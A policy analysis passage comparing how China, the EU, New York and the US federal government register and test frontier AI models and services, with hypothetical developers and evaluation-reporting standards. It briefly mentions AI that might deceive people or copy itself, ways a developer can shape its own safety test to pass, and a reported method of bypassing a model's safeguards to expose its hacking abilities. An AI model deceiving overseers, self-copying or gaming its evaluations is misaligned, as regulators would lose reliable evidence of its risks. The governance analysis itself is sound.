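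There is little to register in the database for now. According to 高, the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. National governments have also been slow. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

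A frontier developer could comply with everything above and have no entry of its own in this database, because the database protects people from bad decisions by particular products and is not a register of the most capable models. If Kestrel can help someone design a nerve agent, that danger exists whether or not recruitment software uses it.

### China's algorithm register

China also created its oldest AI register out of concern about products rather than powerful models. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and three other agencies took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover algorithms that choose or arrange what people see online, such as a video app's feed, and algorithms that assign work, such as those that send couriers to restaurants. The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase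 broad enough to cover most services where many people read, post or talk.

A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service. It submits its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the materials are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to record the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must then display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public information.

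The regulator published its first 30 entries in August 2022, from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The public descriptions give only a few sentences on what an algorithm is for and broadly how it works. For example, a reader can learn that a video app uses what people have watched and liked to predict what they will enjoy. The regulator does not publish the self-assessment.

A second set of rules extended the duty in January 2023 to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. These rules apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to users. The list for deep synthesis alone had more than a thousand entries by mid-2024, because one company may file separately for a chatbot, an image generator and a synthetic voice.

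A system is registration if the agency cannot reject a complete and truthful filing, and this part of the Chinese system meets that test. A company files after it launches, and the rules give incomplete materials as the reason for declining to record a filing.

### Filing a generative AI service

Chatbots face a second, much more demanding procedure. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment as well as enter the algorithm register. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory that develops a model and keeps it inside the company, however capable the model is.

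Suppose a Shanghai company called Larch wants to launch a chatbot. It applies to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration with a form describing the model, its training data and the service, and its own security assessment. It attaches its user agreement, the rules it gave its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Local officials review the papers and question the model through accounts that Larch provides. If they are satisfied, the application goes to the national office for further review. Once Larch receives a filing number, it can open the chatbot to the public.

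The Chinese name for this procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. In practice it is closer to licensing, because Larch cannot safely launch without a filing number and officials can require it to change the model. The first group of large chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023 after completing the procedure.

A company that merely connects its app to another company's filed model registers the app with the local office and tells users which model it relies on. For example, a Chinese travel agency that adds Larch's chatbot to its booking app doesn't have to repeat Larch's tests.

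The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, plus 105 apps that had used the easier route. The number of filed services passed 600 before the end of 2025. Many entries are modest systems for one industry or one company's customers, not frontier models, and any compute threshold would produce a far shorter list. The public list gives the name of the model or service, the company behind it, the province and the date of filing. It doesn't give parameters, training compute or test scores, so readers can distinguish a leading national developer's model from a bank's customer-service system only if they recognise the name.

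### The Chinese security test in numbers

The measures specify little about what a security assessment must contain. The numerical requirements come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and keeps its basic method of question banks, samples and pass marks. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may in theory ignore, though few that want a filing number would do so.

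TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight risks concern violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as stealing business secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that must be especially dependable, such as medical advice.

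Larch has to check what goes into the model and what comes out:

| What Larch checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
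| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Larch must also screen its sources before it collects data from them. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

The main bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20). Larch can distribute the other 870 as it likes, which gives it some room to choose easy subjects.

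A model can also meet an overall pass mark while failing on particular risks. Suppose Larch includes 50 questions on each of four risks, and its chatbot answers all of these unacceptably but every other question well. It fails 200 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, for a score of 90%, and would pass a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions about half the time. A stricter test would set a pass mark for each risk, and officials who put their own questions to the model may in effect do that.

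A developer afraid of offending the censors could make its chatbot refuse any question that mentions China, but it would then pass only one of the tests in the last two rows of the table. The chatbot would pass the test of questions it should refuse and fail the test of questions it should answer, whose subjects include China's political system, culture, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes. Larch therefore has to teach its model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which takes more effort than teaching it to refuse.

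### What a pass means

Much of what counts as unacceptable is political. The first group of risks includes inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image, and undermining national unity. A truthful answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could easily fail, and a chatbot would be more likely to pass if it gave the official account or changed the subject. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well the model withholds facts from its users.

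The test covers more than censorship. The same first group includes terrorism, violence and obscenity, and the other groups deal with discrimination, privacy, business secrets and unreliable medical information, which regulators elsewhere worry about too. The test also requires checks on samples of training data, which New York does not require of anyone. A regulator could keep the test's procedure, including its minimum samples and its check against excessive refusal, and replace the political questions with others.

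The test covers the dangers that prompted proposals for registers in the West much less thoroughly. A general passage in TC260-003 mentions that AI might one day deceive people or copy itself, and that someone might use it to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. Developers should pay attention to these risks, but the standard sets no question bank or pass mark for them. Two chatbots could have the same score on the 31 risks even if one were vastly better at breaking into computer networks, and the required figures would not show the difference.

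Larch also writes the questions for its own test. The standard sets their number and topics, but Larch largely decides how difficult they are, so two companies' scores of 94% aren't comparable. Officials partly compensate for this by asking their own questions, but that makes the result harder to predict or to check from outside.

### Purpose, depth and openness

Following an entry through each system shows how little the word "register" settles:

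| | New York | EU notification | EU high-risk database | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the entry | Large developers | Models with systemic risk | Products for sensitive uses | Services open to the public |
| Timing | Before operating from January 2027 | Within two weeks of meeting the test or knowing the model will | Before sale or use | Before launch |
| Technical content | None | Evidence on the threshold; full documentation on request | Purpose, data used, way of operating | Training data checks, test results, question banks, keywords |
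| Official testing before release | No | Not required | Not by the registrar | Yes |
| What the public sees | Names of developers | List of models | Most of each entry, except restricted uses | Service, company, province, date |

New York registers developers so that it can contact and bill them. The European Commission uses registration to identify models that should carry extra duties, and the EU's high-risk database lets citizens and inspectors look up products. China's regulator decides which chatbots the public may use and, to a considerable degree, what they may say. These purposes explain most of the differences in how much each register requires. New York asks for contact details, such as the home address of Alder's chief lawyer, while China requires a bank of 2,000 questions for testing a chatbot's answers.

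A registrar that collects more information does not necessarily know more about frontier capabilities. China's filings are the longest, but they mostly concern what a chatbot will say to ordinary users. The EU can obtain the figures that matter most for comparing powerful models, provided it asks for them and developers answer honestly. In New York, DIGIT will get its best information from the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are not part of the register.

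How much a register publishes doesn't depend on how much information it collects, either. China publishes the names of hundreds of services and makes companies show their filing numbers to users, so customers can check that a chatbot is legal but not why it passed. New York will publish very little, but its register holds little that would be worth hiding. The EU has yet to decide how much to publish. The Act lets the Commission publish anything from a list of model names to a fairly informative entry for each, as long as it protects trade secrets.

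A model used only inside the company that developed it is the hardest case for all three registers. Suppose Alder trains a successor to Kestrel, gives it only to its own engineers and has no plan to sell it. In China, Alder would have no public service to file. In the European Union, it could argue that it has not put the model on the market and so has no duty to notify. New York's register holds the least information of the three, but DIGIT has the clearest right to hear about such a model and should at least receive any summaries of internal risk that cover it.

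## How standards and risk-management frameworks give filings meaning

The summaries of internal risk that New York will collect are useful only if its staff can tell what developers mean by them. Alder might call Kestrel's biological risk "moderate" while Birch calls the risk from a more capable model "low", because the two companies ran different tests and set different thresholds. A standard can make filings comparable, give the registrar a basis for judging whether a safety framework is adequate, and give legal effect to what a developer has done.

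### Three jobs for a standard

Even training compute, which is a single number, is comparable between filings only if the rules agree on what to count. New York's statute does not mention the compute a developer uses to generate training text with another model. Suppose Kestrel's own training took 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and an older Alder model with 500 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens of the training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the writing took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 operations. Including those operations brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26 and makes Alder a frontier developer, while leaving them out puts Alder just below the threshold. The recitals of the EU's AI Act do count the generation of synthetic data, so Alder could honestly give two governments different figures for the same model.

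Checking whether a developer kept its safety promises is easier than supplying a standard to judge them by. Suppose a developer, Alder, promises in its safety framework to delay a release if the model can guide an untrained person through half the steps of growing a dangerous virus. A registrar can find out whether Alder kept that promise, but Alder chose the threshold itself, and another developer, Birch, may have chosen 90%. A standard could set one threshold for everyone, or at least specify what evidence a developer needs to justify its own.

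The EU gives standards legal effect through a "presumption of conformity". A European standards body writes a standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that companies relying on such a "harmonised" standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. These companies no longer have to prove that they comply, though an inspector can still prove a breach.

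American laws more often use a safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it meets stated conditions. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. Both devices can protect a company that has followed a weak standard. If Alder could earn a safe harbour by writing good policy documents, it would gain legal protection without the registrar learning anything more about Kestrel.

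### One biological result, filed two ways

Suppose Alder and Birch both have to report how well their models answer questions about handling viruses, and no standard applies. Alder files "Virology troubleshooting: 59%. Biological risk: low." Birch files "Virology troubleshooting: 44%. Biological risk: low." An official reading the two entries would probably conclude that Alder's model is better at this.

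Both scores could come from the same model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a real case. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The older o1 also scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no better. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had apparently stopped telling strong models apart. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it.)

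The two formats also differ in how often guessing succeeds. A guesser succeeds 20% of the time when only one of five statements is right, but about 3% of the time when any combination could be right, because there are then 31 possible answers.

The two entries also omit which version of the model was tested and how many questions the test had. Alder may have tested the version of Kestrel that it sells, which refuses many questions about viruses. A low score would then reflect those refusals more than Kestrel's knowledge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. On a test that short, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, even if the questions are a fair sample of the subject.

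An official also cannot tell whether 44% is high. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that would fill most of these gaps. It has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works, how testers got the best out of the model, the scores, the human comparison and the conclusions. If Alder switched to the harder format and reported its result this way, the entry might change as follows (the figures are invented):

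| | Alder's entry without a standard | Alder's entry under a reporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 59% | 44% on average over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 38% to 50% |
| Test | "Virology troubleshooting" | 300 questions; the model must select every correct answer; one sample question attached |
| Model tested | Kestrel | Kestrel 1.0 with safeguards switched off; prompts and tools listed |
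| Comparison | None | 30 virologists averaged 24% on the same questions |
| Conclusion | "Low risk" | Alder said before testing that a score below the experts' average would rule out concern; Kestrel scored above it |

The score has gone down and the entry has become much more worrying. An official who reads it knows to ask what Alder did next. If Birch reports in the same way, the official can also compare the two models.

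The official still doesn't know whether Kestrel would help an amateur make a weapon. Finding out takes a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover these studies. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that their standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so Alder's report could meet the standard even if its test was bad.

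Developers could meet much of such a standard without great effort. Reed and colleagues graded three reports against STREAM, all of them published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They found that each of 16 of the 23 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would overturn the conclusion. All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

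Some of this detail would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave dangerous details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. A registrar that keeps filings confidential could be that body. The registrar would also have to choose a format for reporting evaluations, because STREAM has alternatives. *EvalCards* (2025), for instance, proposes another and tries it on three models, including Gemini Flash 2.0.

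### Frameworks for managing risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At Alder, governing would include deciding who has the authority to stop a release. Mapping would mean working out who might misuse Kestrel and how. The staff who run the virology test are measuring, and Alder's managers are managing when they use the result to decide whether to add safeguards or delay the release.

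A registrar could use the four functions as headings for a filing, which would make some omissions obvious. If a developer describes twenty tests but names nobody who can act on the results, it has left the "govern" heading empty. But the framework sets no limits of its own, so the registrar can't use it to decide whether Alder passed. Alder and Birch could both carry out all four functions and truthfully file that they follow the framework, even if they got the same score on the same test and made opposite decisions about release.

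NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023 and was revising it in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A filing that refers to "the NIST framework" will need to give the edition, even though those deletions have little to do with viruses or hacking.

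ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, goes further because a company can be certified against it. An outside auditor checks whether the company has an AI management system, meaning policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and regular reviews of them. Standard Intelligence (2026) counts it among the most relevant international standards for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, along with ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management.

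The certificate covers how the company works, not any particular model. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, four months before it released Claude Opus 4. If Alder gets a certificate in March and releases a far more capable Kestrel in June, the certificate stays the same. An auditor might check that Alder assesses biological risk before each release, that somebody signs the assessment and that Alder keeps a copy, but wouldn't repeat the virology test or decide whether 44% is too high. For a registrar, the certificate is modest evidence that the company keeps proper records, which matters because a filing based on bad records is likely to be wrong.

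### American guidance on tests and misuse

NIST and its testing centre, CAISI, have also been writing guidance that is closer to a registrar's needs. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers deliberate harm by people who use a model, and has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. A registrar could use it to see what a competent developer should have considered. It is weaker as a standard to measure developers against, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among its five requested changes.

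NIST does not appear to have taken its guidance on managing misuse risk past a second draft. It accepted comments until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the guidance as "processing consultation" that December.

Work on measurement has moved faster. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmark tests, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and grades the answers. It covers choosing a test that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that the draft neglected reliability.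 Kestrel might score 60% because it always answers the same 60% of questions correctly, or because it answers every question correctly six times in ten. In the second case, someone who can ask the same question repeatedly would learn much more from it.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, proposes a better way to calculate the uncertainty in a score. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it gave a more precise estimate than current techniques. With such a method, a registrar could tell whether a gap of four points between Alder and Birch is likely to be real.

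*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint advice issued in July 2026 by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that testers always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they needn't always use the same prompts. A prompt that works well on Kestrel may work poorly on Birch's model, so identical prompts can make Birch's model look safer than it is. A registrar that wants to know the most each model can do should standardise the grading and let each developer, or an outside tester, find the prompts that work best. The advice doesn't cover uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards or the interpretation of results, which are among the things that matter most in judging biological risk.

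NIST also began an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses blind test data, meaning questions that no developer has seen. This addresses the common problem that a model may have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme is starting with models that interpret images, so it won't help with virology yet.

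No law requires developers to follow any of this guidance. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not use it as a yardstick.

### The EU's code and the European standards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the instrument best suited to a register of frontier models. It was written for their developers, and its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The International Network notes that the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the virology example, a result has internal validity if it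 comes from Kestrel's knowledge and not from a grading error. It has external validity if it holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if another team can get the same result.

The code also gives officials some help in judging a developer's risk limits. Signatories define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable, but they have to justify those choices to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them. An official who thinks Alder accepts too much risk therefore has a document to argue from.

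The code's legal effect is fairly weak. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has endorsed it, and the AI Act lets providers rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but this gives them less than a presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show compliance in some other way. A registrar may therefore get a carefully structured report from a signatory and something quite different from a competitor that has not signed.

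The standards that carry a presumption of conformity mostly cover other products. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in 2023 and revised its request in 2025. The request covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not frontier models as such.

The committee's first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it gives providers of high-risk systems a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The small Berlin company that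 builds a recruitment tool on Kestrel can use the standard long before the company's main duties begin in December 2027, but Alder can't use it to show that the biological risk from Kestrel itself has been dealt with.

Other parts of the set are unfinished. The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, went out to national members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Even when final, it will cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from particular products, so a frontier register could borrow its vocabulary but not much of its content.

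### How New York and California refer to standards

The two American states with the most developed frontier laws don't tell developers which standards to follow. The New York State Senate bill requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe in detail how the developer handles "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". California's law has almost the same wording. Alder could fill this part of its framework with a page on its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, how it reports biological tests, and NIST's four functions.

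This duty is light, but New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If Alder writes "we report all biological evaluations in line with STREAM", the state can enforce that voluntary standard against it. A breach would be much harder to prove if Alder wrote only that "STREAM informs our approach to reporting". The law therefore gives careful companies a reason to be vague, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits how much credit they can claim for standards they barely use.

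Alder can also change its framework, for example by dropping a standard. It has thirty days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, but neither DIGIT nor anyone else has to approve the change. The American Enterprise Institute defends this general approach, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

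New York's only real safe harbour lets developers report incidents under a federal requirement that DIGIT has accepted. A developer must declare that it will use the federal route, and if it then breaks the federal requirement, it also breaks New York's law. There is no similar safe harbour for safety frameworks. A developer that follows every NIST document gets no presumption in New York that its framework is adequate, partly because the law doesn't require the framework to be adequate.

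### Should a register come with minimum standards?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to fill that gap. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for safety frameworks. The proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file their frameworks with the regulator, which would publish them in a catalogue very like a register.

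Each framework would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are good enough, what result would make it act, and when it would tell the government. The regulator would review the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' own commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and the findings of its examiners.

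ARI separates two questions that the state laws don't distinguish, whether Alder does what its framework promises and whether that promise is good enough. If the framework allows Alder to release Kestrel until the model can guide an amateur through 90% of the steps to making a dangerous virus, Alder complies by releasing it at 89%. An official can object to the 90% threshold only if there is a minimum standard that frameworks must meet.

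McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2024 that AI evaluations, incident reporting and laboratory security were too immature for mandatory standards. They argued that a register that enforced standards too early would slow releases and antagonise developers, and that nobody would understand the rules' effects well. They wanted governments to fund the development of better international standards and review them every year or two, so that the register could adopt good ones as they appeared.

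Part of the disagreement is about timing. Models have become much more capable since 2024, and ARI can point to three states that now require safety frameworks but set no requirements for their quality. But the measurement problem that worried McKernon and colleagues remains. NIST made almost the same argument in January 2026 when it called for comments on its draft.

ARI's rule that standards may only rise depends heavily on good measurement. The regulator could relax a particular technical requirement if science advanced, as long as the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. To apply that rule to biological risk, the regulator would have to measure the margin before and after the change, using a test whose results are comparable over time. Such comparisons can easily go wrong, since a change of answer format lowered o3's score from 59% to 44%.

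The rising minimum standard would also affect what developers are willing to reveal. ARI says a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the government to demand more in the next cycle. A rich company might welcome this because its competitors would have to catch up, but a company that found the safeguard expensive might prefer not to demonstrate it.

The government could take a position between these by making developers report their biological tests in a standard form without requiring any particular score or test. McKernon and colleagues already propose that developers report how they ran their evaluations, so a common format would add little work, and they expected a register to create standards for reporting. The evidence for requiring this much is fairly good, because companies already publish most of the information somewhere, but it is much weaker for a binding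 maximum score on a virology test. Of the standards discussed here, China's has the most exact pass marks, and those mostly concern what a chatbot says about politics and society.

### Who should write the standards?

If laws are going to rely on standards, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public couldn't find out who the experts worked for. It argued that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents because harmonised standards have the force of law behind them.

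The EU's Court of Justice has given some support to the argument that citizens shouldn't have to pay to find out what a legal duty means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest required the Commission to release several standards on toy safety, which standards bodies normally sell.

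In its defence, the Commission said that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity, which it supervises but doesn't carry out. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission will decide whether each finished standard is good enough to cite. It also requires a report every six months on how the standards bodies have included small companies and civil society.

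That is more supervision than the complaint implied, but it leaves the central question open. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. It is hard to see how an institution can be confident that a committee is balanced without knowing who employs its members. Other groups do take part, including ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Its involvement doesn't show how much influence it had in a committee whose November 2025 meeting drew around 200 registrations, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

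Industry's influence on standards committees also has an innocent explanation. Most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build such models, and a committee without them might write a test that no laboratory could run. ARI agrees that developers have the deepest expertise and should contribute, but would leave the final text to the regulator. This deals with the conflict of interest, but the regulator then needs staff who can tell when a developer's technical objection is really a commercial one.

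Slow standard-setting is the more serious problem for frontier AI. About three years passed between the Commission's first request and the adoption of EN 18286. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 200-fold in that time. Late standards can also delay the law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the delays had strengthened calls to pause the high-risk rules, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later postponed them.

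CEN and CENELEC responded with an exceptional measure that lets them publish a draft without a formal vote if it gets a positive result when it goes out to national members and the public. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that stage will then wait for the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but a standard that leaves known objections unanswered has a weaker claim to consensus.

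Consensus is worth some delay because many countries can use the finished standard. Members of CEN and CENELEC have to adopt a European standard as their national one, and an international standard can be used much more widely. If regulators in New York, Brussels and Tokyo all accepted one method of counting compute, Alder would calculate Kestrel's total once, and officials could compare filings across borders. One government's staff could write a method sooner, but Alder might then need a separate calculation for each jurisdiction.

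These benefits and drawbacks vary with the kind of standard. A committee can spend three years on a standard for quality management, because the advice to assign responsibilities and keep records hardly changes when models improve. It can also take some time over a standard for calculating compute, since the arithmetic is stable. But a standard that names a particular virology test could be out of date before the committee votes on it. A registrar should put the durable parts, such as what a filing must explain about any test, into a formal standard, and keep the list of recommended tests in a separate document that its own staff can revise every few months.

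## Which agency should keep the register, and with what powers

A registrar that revises its list of recommended tests every few months needs legal authority to do so. The first US attempt to collect filings on frontier models got that authority from an executive order and lasted less than fifteen months.

### A reporting duty without a statute

On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity, which gave officials a way to look for companies that, like Birch, did not report a model.

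The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey companies about their capacity to supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, already used it to survey manufacturers. In late January 2024, the White House announced that it was using the Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September, BIS proposed a quarterly reporting rule. A developer that expected to cross the threshold within six months would have had to notify the bureau and then answer its questions within 30 days.

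BIS never finalised the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

An executive order can evidently start a flow of filings within months, but the next president can stop it immediately. The rescission ended the duty to file but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could revive the scheme as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Act was an awkward basis for a register because it concerns industrial capacity, and critics doubted that it covered questions such as whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to answer was a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run.

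### Voluntary review and a compulsory letter

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, runs the classified benchmarks of hacking ability that determine which models the review covers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

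The order creates no register, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service says the criteria might be too narrow or the review too short to find a problem. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves agencies to define "covered frontier model." Because the benchmarks are classified, a hospital considering buying Kestrel could not tell for itself whether the government regards Kestrel as a covered model.

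Ten days after this voluntary order, the government imposed a mandatory requirement. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular item now needs an export licence. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after a reported method of bypassing their safeguards threatened to expose their full hacking abilities. Under export law, giving a foreign national access inside the United States can count as an export, so the letter applied even to some of Anthropic's own employees.

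Anthropic could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had effectively withdrawn a commercial model from the world market and allowed it back within 18 days, without a statute written for the purpose.

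The department could act quickly, which matters if a model is helping people break into computers. But if Birch had an equally capable model with the same weakness, a letter to Anthropic did not address it. A register with comparable test results would have helped officials find such a model, though they would still have needed a legal power to restrict it.

The case also shows why companies might prefer legislation. In a commentary on a House draft, the Institute for Law & AI calls it a serious problem when officials use authorities not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. In an August letter released by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), five Democratic senators complained about case-by-case regulation and opaque standards for judging national security risk.

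### The FRONTIER Act's register of developers

Two of the federal bills introduced in July 2026 would create a register. The first, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The register in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows New York's. A large frontier developer would file its names, offices, owners and three contacts, with the same 5% and 50% ownership rules, and would pay a fee. It would renew the filing every year, rather than every two years as in New York. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep the register and publish a list of the developers that had filed. A developer that operated without a current filing, filed false information or failed to pay would owe $10,000 a day. The bill includes no ground for refusing a complete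 and truthful filing, so it would create a registration system rather than a licensing system.

The bill defines "large" differently than New York does. Over the previous 36 months, the company and its affiliates must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Suppose Alder earned $200 million a year and spent $3 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to register federally but not in New York, where the revenue threshold is $500 million a year. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales would not have to register with either.

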